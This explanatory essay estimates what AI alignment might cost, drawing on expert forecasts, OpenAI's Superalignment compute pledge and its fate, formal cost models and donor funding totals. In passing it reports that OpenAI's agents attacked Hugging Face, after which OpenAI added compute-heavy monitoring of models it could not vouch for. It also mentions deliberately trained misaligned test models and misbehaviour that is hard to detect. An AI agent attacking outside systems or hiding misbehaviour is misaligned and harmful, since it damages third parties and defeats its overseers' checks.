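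That total may be too low. It includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on an estimate of 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. Multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The lower range could still be right if there were far fewer inspectors in the early decades, but the calculation is accurate only to within a factor of several.

The conversions for the other two benchmarks are rougher. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. If it averaged half that over ten years, the programme took two million person-years. For P versus NP, Rethink Priorities used an estimate of one million hours of work, or about 500 researcher-years.

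| Mark on Olah's scale | Approximate labour | Cost at $200,000 per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years | $3 billion to $6 billion |
| Apollo programme | 2 million person-years | $400 billion |
| P versus NP | 500 person-years so far | $100 million so far |

Apollo cost more than $250 billion in today's prices, so the conversion isn't wildly off. Olah ranked P versus NP as harder than Apollo, yet people have spent far less on it than on stopping boilers from exploding. This is partly because the problem is still open, so its final cost is unknown. But money also helps less with a problem like this. In 1961 engineers broadly knew what a moon rocket had to do, and NASA could divide the work among thousands of contractors. A donor who gave $10 billion to research on P versus NP would find few people with promising ideas about it. It therefore makes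 sense to ask for a dollar estimate if alignment is like Apollo, but if it is like P versus NP, the estimate would be little help in predicting when anyone will succeed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, used the graph in a forum post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most current models were pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away misbehaviour that is easy to detect, he would place it between trivial and the steam engine. He remained very worried because he expected future models to have problems that are harder to detect.

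The author of the 2026 post also asked whether the work would be finished before very capable AI arrives, and answered "Very likely not".

### Decades of work

Yudkowsky gave his clearest later estimate, measured in years, in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its capabilities at the time, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By that estimate, a few years of well-funded work would be far too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

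Yudkowsky didn't think the finished solution would be expensive to apply. In *AGI Ruin* he imagined receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thought people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thought the decades would be needed to find those ideas. Scientists usually find such ideas by trial and error, but he expected the first serious failure with a superintelligence to leave no chance for a second attempt, however much money was available.

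In 2000 he had pictured a whole seed AI project costing less than a large company's Y2K repairs. The later estimate is higher even though it covers only the safety work.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

Four months after the *Time* article, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, is one of the few statements that give both a deadline and a resource. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to the problem over those four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to do the work.

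Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an existing alignment method, works only if people can judge what the model does, and they won't be able to judge a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human. OpenAI could then use vast amounts of compute to run this research on a large scale and align more capable systems step by step.

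The plan depended on being able to trust the first automated researcher. The team would need a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help assess other AI systems. It would then automate the search for problems in the model's behaviour and internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

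The Singularity Institute had budgeted mainly for people, but under this plan most of the cost would be compute, because OpenAI expected machines to do most of the research. OpenAI's team had about 25 people left when it closed. A team of that size working for four years supplies 100 researcher-years, which would cost $100 million even at $1 million per researcher-year. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the 20 percent would cover the large-scale stage or only getting the first automated researcher to work.

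OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it might not succeed, but was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem. Unlike the early plans, the announcement includes a test of success. According to a footnote, a solution must come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI would therefore not be the only judge, though experts could disagree about whether the test had been met.

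### A fifth of what?

The phrase "secured to date" fixed the pledge to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units by then, it was promising 20 units over four years. If it acquired another 900 units by 2027, those 20 would be 2 percent of the total. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". That was fair in 2023, when no other company had promised anything similar, but the pledge was bound to become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew quickly.

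The schedule was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team who said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year with the rest in the final year.

It is also debatable who was meant to receive the compute. OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It called the Superalignment team its main bet in basic research but did not say that the team would get the whole amount.

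### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

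According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and former employees had reason to be careful because they could lose their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". There is therefore good evidence that the team received far less than a fifth, though the evidence about why is weaker. Five sources thought access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

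It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise in the narrowest sense. The third reading of the schedule, under which most of the compute was due in the fourth year, would allow an allocation of 1 or 2 percent a year. That reading stopped being plausible for the team when it was disbanded in May 2024. OpenAI could still meet the pledge through other teams by July 2027, but nobody outside the company could confirm it without an agreed way of counting the compute.

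Sutskever and Leike left that month. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research. The team had lasted a little over ten months of a planned 48.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They said that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and put less emphasis on theoretical ways to make future models safe. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports OpenAI's view that safety researchers would be isolated from everyone else if they weren't moved, although Holmes, who wrote it, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who sits with the people training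 a model may well have more influence on it, but a separate team lets outsiders see what a company is spending on a problem and lets the team's leaders complain when they don't get the resources.

More people left over the summer. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that, by a former researcher's count, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

The four-year timeline was never tested as a forecast, because the company gave the team only a small part of the resources it had promised and disbanded the team in less than a year.

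### Where the goal stands in 2026

With seven months left, OpenAI doesn't treat the problem as solved. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a long warning about the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. A commentary with the same title (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as saying that alignment is the core problem of AI research and that nobody is prepared for the consequences of self-improving AI. Pachocki expects such AI within a few years.

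OpenAI has made more progress on automating research than on alignment. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says that on the day of Pachocki's warning, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every workday by a person. Altman had said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that is a fair description of the machine in the 2023 plan, OpenAI now expects to build it eight months after the deadline for solving the problem with its help. And agents that do a lot of research can't necessarily be trusted to do alignment research, which was the part that needed validation and stress tests.

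A second 20 percent figure, unrelated to the 2023 pledge, appeared in August 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely and stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute cost of the work it covers. At that rate, monitoring a $10 million training job costs another $2 million, and the expense recurs with each job. This money goes to watching models whose aims nobody can vouch for, whereas the 2023 pledge was meant to fund research that would make them trustworthy.

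Brockman said in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He may be right, but the remark can't be compared with the 20 percent, because he didn't say how much compute he meant or what he counted as safety and alignment.

### A third of the budget

In October 2023, three months after OpenAI's pledge, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors proposed a larger share. They called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version of their paper in May 2024 with the same demand.

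A third of a company's research budget grows with the budget. If the budget rises from $3 billion to $30 billion, the third rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, whereas OpenAI's pledge, a share of a fixed stock, would have stayed the same. This keeps safety research from being left behind. But the third is a figure for how much spending is justified, not an estimate of what alignment costs, because a problem doesn't become ten times as expensive when a company becomes ten times as rich.

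The category is also broad. Ethical use includes work on bias and misuse, so a company could reach a third while spending little on alignment.

### Percentages and conditions instead of totals

None of these statements from OpenAI, Anthropic or the academics gives a total dollar cost for alignment. Some of the reasons are probably commercial. A company that names a total reveals something about its compute and gives journalists a number to check, as OpenAI found in 2024.

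There may also be better reasons. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, argues against relying on one brilliant idea that an AI scientist might discover. Barak expects safety to need several imperfect layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure, before and after companies release their models. This directly challenges the hope behind the Superalignment plan. It also makes a total hard to state, since on this view, as on Großmann's, the work never ends.

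AI agents also make it harder to estimate how much labour alignment would take. If a laboratory's agents do several days of work for each day an employee works, and their work is as good, the laboratory might complete 1,000 researcher-years of work with far fewer people than a forecaster in 2012 would have assumed. Most of the bill would then be for chips. A forecaster would have to predict the price and quality of the agents' labour several years ahead, as well as the difficulty of the problem.

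OpenAI's latest proposal would not require anyone to estimate the cost of safeguards in advance. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. Besides any money they spent on safeguards, the companies would face delays, whose length would depend on how hard alignment turned out to be and on who decided that the safeguards were good enough.

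## Estimates calculated from formal models

AI companies have avoided giving a total cost for alignment, but a few researchers have calculated figures from explicit assumptions. These calculations show what someone must assume to reach a given figure and how much that figure should change as people spend money without success, but they can't show how hard alignment is.

### When the cost could be almost anything

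In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It covers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. At the time, many people thought of alignment as something close to the second example. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but someone could roughly estimate the cost.

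Cotton-Barratt assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, which is the amount that must be spent to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, so he picked a lowest plausible cost, a, and a highest, b, and used a log-uniform distribution, which treats every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. The cost is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $10 billion and $100 billion.

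The chance of success follows from this. On a logarithmic scale the plausible range has length ln b − ln a, or ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who has spent x has covered the stretch from a to x, whose length is ln(x/a). All parts of the range are equally likely, so the chance that D lies in the covered stretch is its share of the whole:

chance of success by total spending x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

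The slope of this formula gives the effect of one more dollar. The slope of ln x is 1/x, and ln(b/a) is a constant, so:

chance added by an extra dollar = 1 / (x × ln(b/a))

The value of the extra dollar is this chance multiplied by the value of a solution, so it also falls as 1/x. A dollar added after $1 billion has been spent does a hundredth as much good as one added after $10 million.

Suppose a is $1 million and b is $1 trillion. Then b/a is one million, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. Doubling total spending adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm of spending, which is 5 percent of 13.8. Each doubling therefore raises the chance by about 5 percentage points, whether spending goes from $2 million to $4 million or from $200 billion to $400 billion. The chance reaches 50 percent at $1 billion, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

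The mean cost is about $72 billion, much higher than this median, because the most expensive possibilities dominate the average. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore report costs that differ by a factor of 72 if one gave the median and the other the mean.

### After a billion dollars without success

If people spend $1 billion and the problem is still open, D must be more than $1 billion. The remaining values keep their relative odds, and the range now runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $32 billion, the square root of $1 billion times $1 trillion.

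| Spent without success | Median total cost | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| $10 million | $3.2 billion | 6% |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 8% |
| $1 billion | $32 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 15% |
| $100 billion | $316 billion | 30% |

By this reckoning, a forecaster who first estimates $1 billion and later raises the estimate to $32 billion has done nothing wrong. If forecasters give honest medians, actual costs will exceed half of them. In this example, even a hundredfold overrun had a one in six chance.

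The odds in the last column rise because the model assumes that the cost is at most $1 trillion, so success becomes certain as spending approaches that limit. The essay also describes a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and gives each doubling of spending the same chance of success, however many earlier doublings have failed. If that chance is 10 percent, the median cost after $1 billion has been spent without success is about $96 billion, three times the figure in the table.

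### Changing the assumptions

Any estimate of the remaining cost depends most on the upper limit, b, which is also the number with the least evidence behind it. With b at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the median starts at $10 billion and rises to $316 billion after $1 billion has been spent without success. With b at $100 billion, it starts at $316 million and rises to $10 billion. The lower limit, a, stops mattering once spending passes it, so after $1 billion the median is the same whether a was $10,000 or $10 million.

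The Global Priorities Project essay classes a problem as being of unknown difficulty only if no single order of magnitude has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing the cost. The example with a $1 trillion limit passes this test at first, because each order of magnitude has about a 17 percent chance. After $1 billion is spent without success, only three orders of magnitude remain, each with a 33 percent chance, so the problem fails the test even though the only new information is that $1 billion was not enough.

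The model also assumes that a solution exists. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. He replied that the formula gives the chance of success if the task is possible, and that people should multiply it by the probability that the task is possible. Suppose someone is initially 80 percent sure that alignment is solvable. After $1 billion has been spent without success, they should be 67 percent sure, and total spending would have to reach $178 billion for an even chance of success. After $100 billion without success, they should be only 40 percent sure, so no amount of further spending would give an even chance.

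Part of the work may have a predictable price. If applying any solution costs a known $10 billion in computing power, while the research costs anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion as before, the total has a two-thirds chance of falling between $10 billion and $20 billion. This estimate looks precise only because the known computing cost is large enough to hide the uncertainty about the research.

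The chance of success also depends on how much research the money buys. If doubling the budget mostly raises salaries and produces only 10 percent more work, it would add 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 5. Some research may also be on the wrong track. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a problem-solver who thinks of approaches without knowing how good they are, and whose effort leads to success only on the good ones. In that model, spending $1 billion without success could mean that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad, whereas the log-uniform formula treats every failure as evidence of difficulty.

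The last major assumption is that success is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt later considered a field with many separate problems. In one example there are 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among those still unsolved. The first 1,000 units of effort solve 58 problems and the next 1,000 solve 23. If alignment is like this, with every solved problem making AI somewhat safer, safety improves gradually as spending grows, and it is more useful to estimate how much safety each further sum buys than a single "cost to solve". But if one unsolved problem is enough to cause a disaster, the total cost depends on the hardest problem, and early successes are little help in estimating it.

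### What difficulty does to the next dollar

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) presents a model to help donors choose between causes. Its quick formula for the benefit of an extra dollar is p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is the total spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y.

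Cotton-Barratt applied the logarithmic model to fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that the benefits would be $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times what it has been so far. On these guesses, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit. If the even chance came only at ten thousand times past spending, fusion would be a hundred times harder, but the logarithm would only double, so the benefit of each extra dollar would halve to about $11.

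Cotton-Barratt considered it fortunate that a donor can badly misjudge the difficulty and still make a sensible choice, because difficulty is the input people know least about. But a hundredfold error in the difficulty produces a hundredfold error in the estimated total cost.

### The 2011 "marginal effect of a dollar"

Three years earlier, a few participants at a rationality training camp had spent an evening calculating the effect of a dollar on the risk from AI. The resulting forum post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, assumes that one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, will have the key insight that leads to AGI, and that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. It concludes that donors should fund good safety papers to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously.

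| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk from AI at the time | 10% |
| Researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade | 30% |
| Cost of one good paper (a graduate student for a year) | $100,000 |

A hundred papers would cost $10 million and cut the risk by 30 percent of 10 percent, or 3 percentage points. That is a reduction of 3 in a billion per dollar. With seven billion people alive, it comes to an expected 21 lives saved per dollar, or about five cents per life. The post gives "a little over two" lives per dollar, which is too low by a factor of ten because of an arithmetic error.

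The post's author distrusted such a large result, and wrote that it would take a further penalty of at least a thousandfold before this stopped being an extraordinarily good deal. Commenters proposed reasons for a penalty. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who cares about safety doesn't thereby know how to build a safe AI. At best, such a researcher could stop work, which would only cause a delay until someone else had the same idea. Carl Shulman pointed out that reckless projects are likely to move faster than careful ones, so the winner would not be a random draw. He also thought that many of the same assumptions would make the Singularity Institute's own plan to build a safe AI look better than it was.

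Another reader proposed dividing the result by 10 because someone else might soon have the same insight, and by another 30 because most of the persuaded researchers would not be careful in the right way. That would raise the cost to about $14 per life, which is still very cheap. Both adjustments were also guesses, and another commenter concluded that a simple model by very clever people can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

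The calculation covers only the cost of persuading people that alignment matters, and assumes that they can then solve it at no extra cost. Yudkowsky wrote that if he believed this, he would put practically all his effort into publicity and academic outreach.

### Finishing before capability research does

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015; FAI stands for Friendly AI) modelled the technical work that the 2011 post had left out. The model has two thresholds, one for the research needed to build any AGI and one for the research needed to build a friendly one. If the world reaches the AGI threshold first, the AGI in the model is unfriendly.

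In this model, the friendliness ratio is the amount of research still needed for Friendly AI divided by the amount still needed for AGI. If Friendly AI needs another 2,000 units and AGI another 200, the ratio is 10. Safety research can also help people build AGI, so a project then does more good than harm only if it produces at least ten units of safety research for every unit of AGI research it contributes. In the model's example, a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 meets this threshold, but a rat-brain simulation with a ratio of 6 makes matters worse even though it contributes to safety.

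The second part of the paper asks how fast a single safety venture would have to work. Call the friendliness ratio f, the venture's yearly output v, and the rest of the world's yearly AGI research W. For each unit of safety research, the venture leaks L units of AGI research. If nobody else does safety research, the venture must produce at least f units for each unit of AGI research in the world, including its own leaks:

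v > f × (W + L × v), which rearranges to v > f × W / (1 − f × L)

With a ratio of 10 and no leaks, the venture must produce ten times as much research as the rest of the world does on AGI. With a leak of 0.05, it must produce twenty times as much. With a leak of 0.1, no amount of research is enough, because the formula's denominator is zero. If a unit of either kind of research takes one researcher-year, and 10,000 people elsewhere work on AGI, even a venture without leaks would need 100,000 researchers.

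Gooen and Shovelain used the ratio of 10 only as an example and did not estimate the real one. The total amount of safety research needed is therefore an input to their model, which calculates how fast that research must be done. If the rest of the world did half as much AGI research each year, the leak-free venture could do the same total work with half the staff over twice as long.

A commenter called jessicat doubted that safety research was a larger job than building AGI. She thought researchers might first reduce Friendly AI to an ordinary AGI problem, and that this reduction could take less work than AGI itself. She thought nobody had done enough to rule out that twenty highly competent mathematician-philosophers could do this in twenty years. That would be 400 researcher-years, or $80 million at $200,000 per researcher-year, though she offered the scenario as a possibility, not a forecast.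 Even then, she expected that the world would be able to build an unfriendly AI before the friendly one was ready, so the friendly AI's builders would have to keep their progress secret.

One author replied that the model's most controversial assumption was that AI turns out friendly or unfriendly at a single moment. The model isn't very useful if people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops. Developers have since built many generations of increasingly capable AI models and adjusted each one after training, which so far looks more like the gradual case.

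Recent versions of the race model drop the threshold and measure the work in computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and safety knowledge gradually lowers the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety, with most of the extra work done early, lowers it to 51 percent. Customers lose about two months' worth of services over 18 months. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These starting risks are assumptions, and the laboratory does not finish solving alignment in either case.

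A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the main scenario, with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months, and meeting the risk limit takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If each halving took a little over five months, the laboratory would run out of time. The regulator therefore can't make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. Uncertainty about that productivity also makes the total cost of alignment hard to estimate.

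### Jones's model

Jones calculates justified spending from the value of the lives at stake. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

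Those sums assume that the money removes the whole risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones models people who divide their income between consumption and reducing the danger, which arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and half of that cannot be removed by any amount of spending. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In the model, people do best to keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. For the baseline, Jones calculates that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

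He then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs, zero in 33.1 percent, and between the two in the few that remained. Some summaries of the paper give "1 to 8 percent of GDP", in which 1 percent is a threshold that most runs reached and 8 percent is the average of all runs, so the two figures don't mark a range in which the answer probably lies. Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, which repeats the average and the finding that a third of the runs gave zero, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

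In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when the danger is small or when money does little to reduce it. Making spending a fifth as effective as in the baseline would be enough to bring the best amount down to zero. The best amount is a poor guide to the cost of solving alignment, because it first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the reducible risk, the best amount is 7.2 percent of GDP a year. If it would eliminate 50 percent, the best amount is 15.8 percent, and at 80 percent it is 12.5 percent. A low figure could therefore mean that the problem is easy and needs little money, or that it is so hard that more money would be wasted.

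The baseline result also conflicts with the value of life that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, at $85,000 of GDP per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, so each life saved would cost about $40 million, four times what Jones says a life is worth. In his March 2025 draft, Jones seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years of spending. If all ten years of costs were counted, the first dollar spent would bring only about 40 cents of benefit in the baseline case, and the best amount to spend would be zero. By the same arithmetic, the first dollar would bring about $2 of benefit if the risk were 5 percent, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The case for large spending therefore still holds for people who think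 the risk is that high, but it is much weaker at the risks he simulated.

It is also unclear what the money would buy. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, that people knew what they were giving up during the pandemic and why, but that the nature of an investment in AI safety is less clear. The economist Joshua Gans argued in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, which people won't do because AI is worth too much to them. If he is right, most of Jones's percentage would be income that society gives up by waiting, and little of it would be research spending.

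Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared Jones's value of life with what the United States has spent on asteroid protection. She estimated that about $3 billion had reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. With her value, Jones's formula would put optimal spending at zero in the baseline case. Chevalier still agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. She took the asteroid figure as evidence of how much governments are willing to pay, and warned that countries may rely on one another to pay for AI safety because all of them benefit from it.

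### Cheaper ways to save lives

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's summary of Jones objected that the same money would save far more people, and with much more certainty, if it went to charities that GiveWell recommends. Those charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought that Jones was trying to persuade American policymakers, who usually count only American lives and routinely approve safety rules that cost $10 million per life saved.

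That reply works for a government but not for a donor who can give anywhere. Such a donor needs to know what it costs to save a life by reducing AI risk, whereas Jones's $10 million is the most he would pay to save one. The models' estimates of that cost differ greatly. Jones's baseline implies $40 million per life, which falls to about $1.7 million if all eight billion people count, since extinction would kill everyone. That is still more than 300 times the charities' figure. The 2011 post's inputs give five cents per life. The difference comes mostly from assumptions about how much each dollar reduces the risk, and neither model had any data for those.

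The charities could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each at this scale either. At that price, $310 billion a year would save 62 million people, about as many as die worldwide each year from all causes.

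## What donors have spent

Since 2000, donors have committed between $1.5 billion and $3.2 billion to AI safety, roughly half of it in 2026. The range is wide because funders keep incomplete public records, define AI safety differently and announce money long before anyone spends it. The higher figure equals about four days of spending at the $290 billion a year that Impatient_Longtermist took from Jones's model.

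### The Singularity Institute's accounts

For the first decade, the record is mostly the tax filings of one charity, the Singularity Institute (SIAI). *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), written by someone deciding whether to donate, covers the filings for 2002 to 2009. The institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. In 2007, three people, including Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000, most of that year's donations.

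Not all of the money paid for research. The institute's 2007 conference, the Singularity Summit, cost about $102,000, and in 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803.

The examination has no figures for 2000 or 2001, but later spending gives a rough ceiling. By early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. At that rate it would have spent $5.5 million from 2000 to 2010, which is almost certainly too high, because donations only began to grow quickly in 2006. In 2014 the institute (by then MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent $1.75 million. If they spent that much in each of the three years before, the total for 2000 to 2013 is about $11 million. A low guess for the same period is $3 million, assuming $300,000 a year from 2006 to 2010, $500,000 a year for the next three years and almost nothing before 2006.

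The gap between $3 million and $11 million makes little difference to the overall total. For comparison, Coefficient Giving committed about $11 million a day in August 2026.

### The count for 2014 to 2017

The first count of funding across the whole field appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog in February 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reprints the count, which gives totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

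The count tries to record money when people did the work, not when a donor announced the grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, awarded research grants in 2015. The author assumed that researchers spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Most later totals lack this adjustment, so they are less useful for testing a cost estimate.

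The count includes some money that did not come from donors, for safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, at a guessed $300,000 a year each. The companies had perhaps four to seven of these researchers at the end of 2016, who together would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, though most of DeepMind's had only just arrived.

The author forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called the figure "a very loose guess". Later writers have quoted it as about $9 million, which is close to the forecast without the companies' researchers.

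### Grant databases, 2018 to 2024

From 2018 on, the totals come mostly from databases that list each grant under the year the funder awarded it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, $11 million to spend over five years. The database lists all of it under 2021.

Open Philanthropy awarded about $336 million for AI safety from 2017 to around the end of 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded $53 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, awarded about $10 million, some of it originally from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund gave $20 million to $32 million in 2022 before FTX collapsed. Donors also gave cryptocurrency worth about $20 million to MIRI and $25 million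 to FLI.

These grants total $430 million to $480 million. About $80 million of that is from 2023 and $10 million is from 2017. Open Philanthropy's $336 million may also include grants from 2024, so the low estimate subtracts another $64 million. That leaves $280 million to $390 million for the five years from 2018 to 2022, or $56 million to $78 million a year.

Spending was probably below that average at first. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

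According to a count made in January 2025, funding for 2024 totaled $111 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. About $10 million of the total was government money, and $13 million came from OpenAI and a fund set up by AI companies. Donors gave the remaining amount, roughly $88 million.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations), more than two and a half times what the count found. The count includes $13.2 million from SFF for AI safety and just under $20 million from SFF in all, whereas SFF's own chart shows $41 million for the year. Using the funders' own figures, and adding up to $30 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, would bring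 the 2024 total to about $250 million.

### What funders expect to give in 2026

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, keeps a digest of the main funders. The November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has these figures:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own statements |
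| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate from grants it was preparing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own statement that it would give "up to" this much |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Its published recommendations |
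| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Mostly estimates |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The bulletin says its numbers are often "best guesses". Some funders in it also pass money to others, so some money may be counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. In the cases the bulletin identifies, the overlap is small compared with $1.85 billion.

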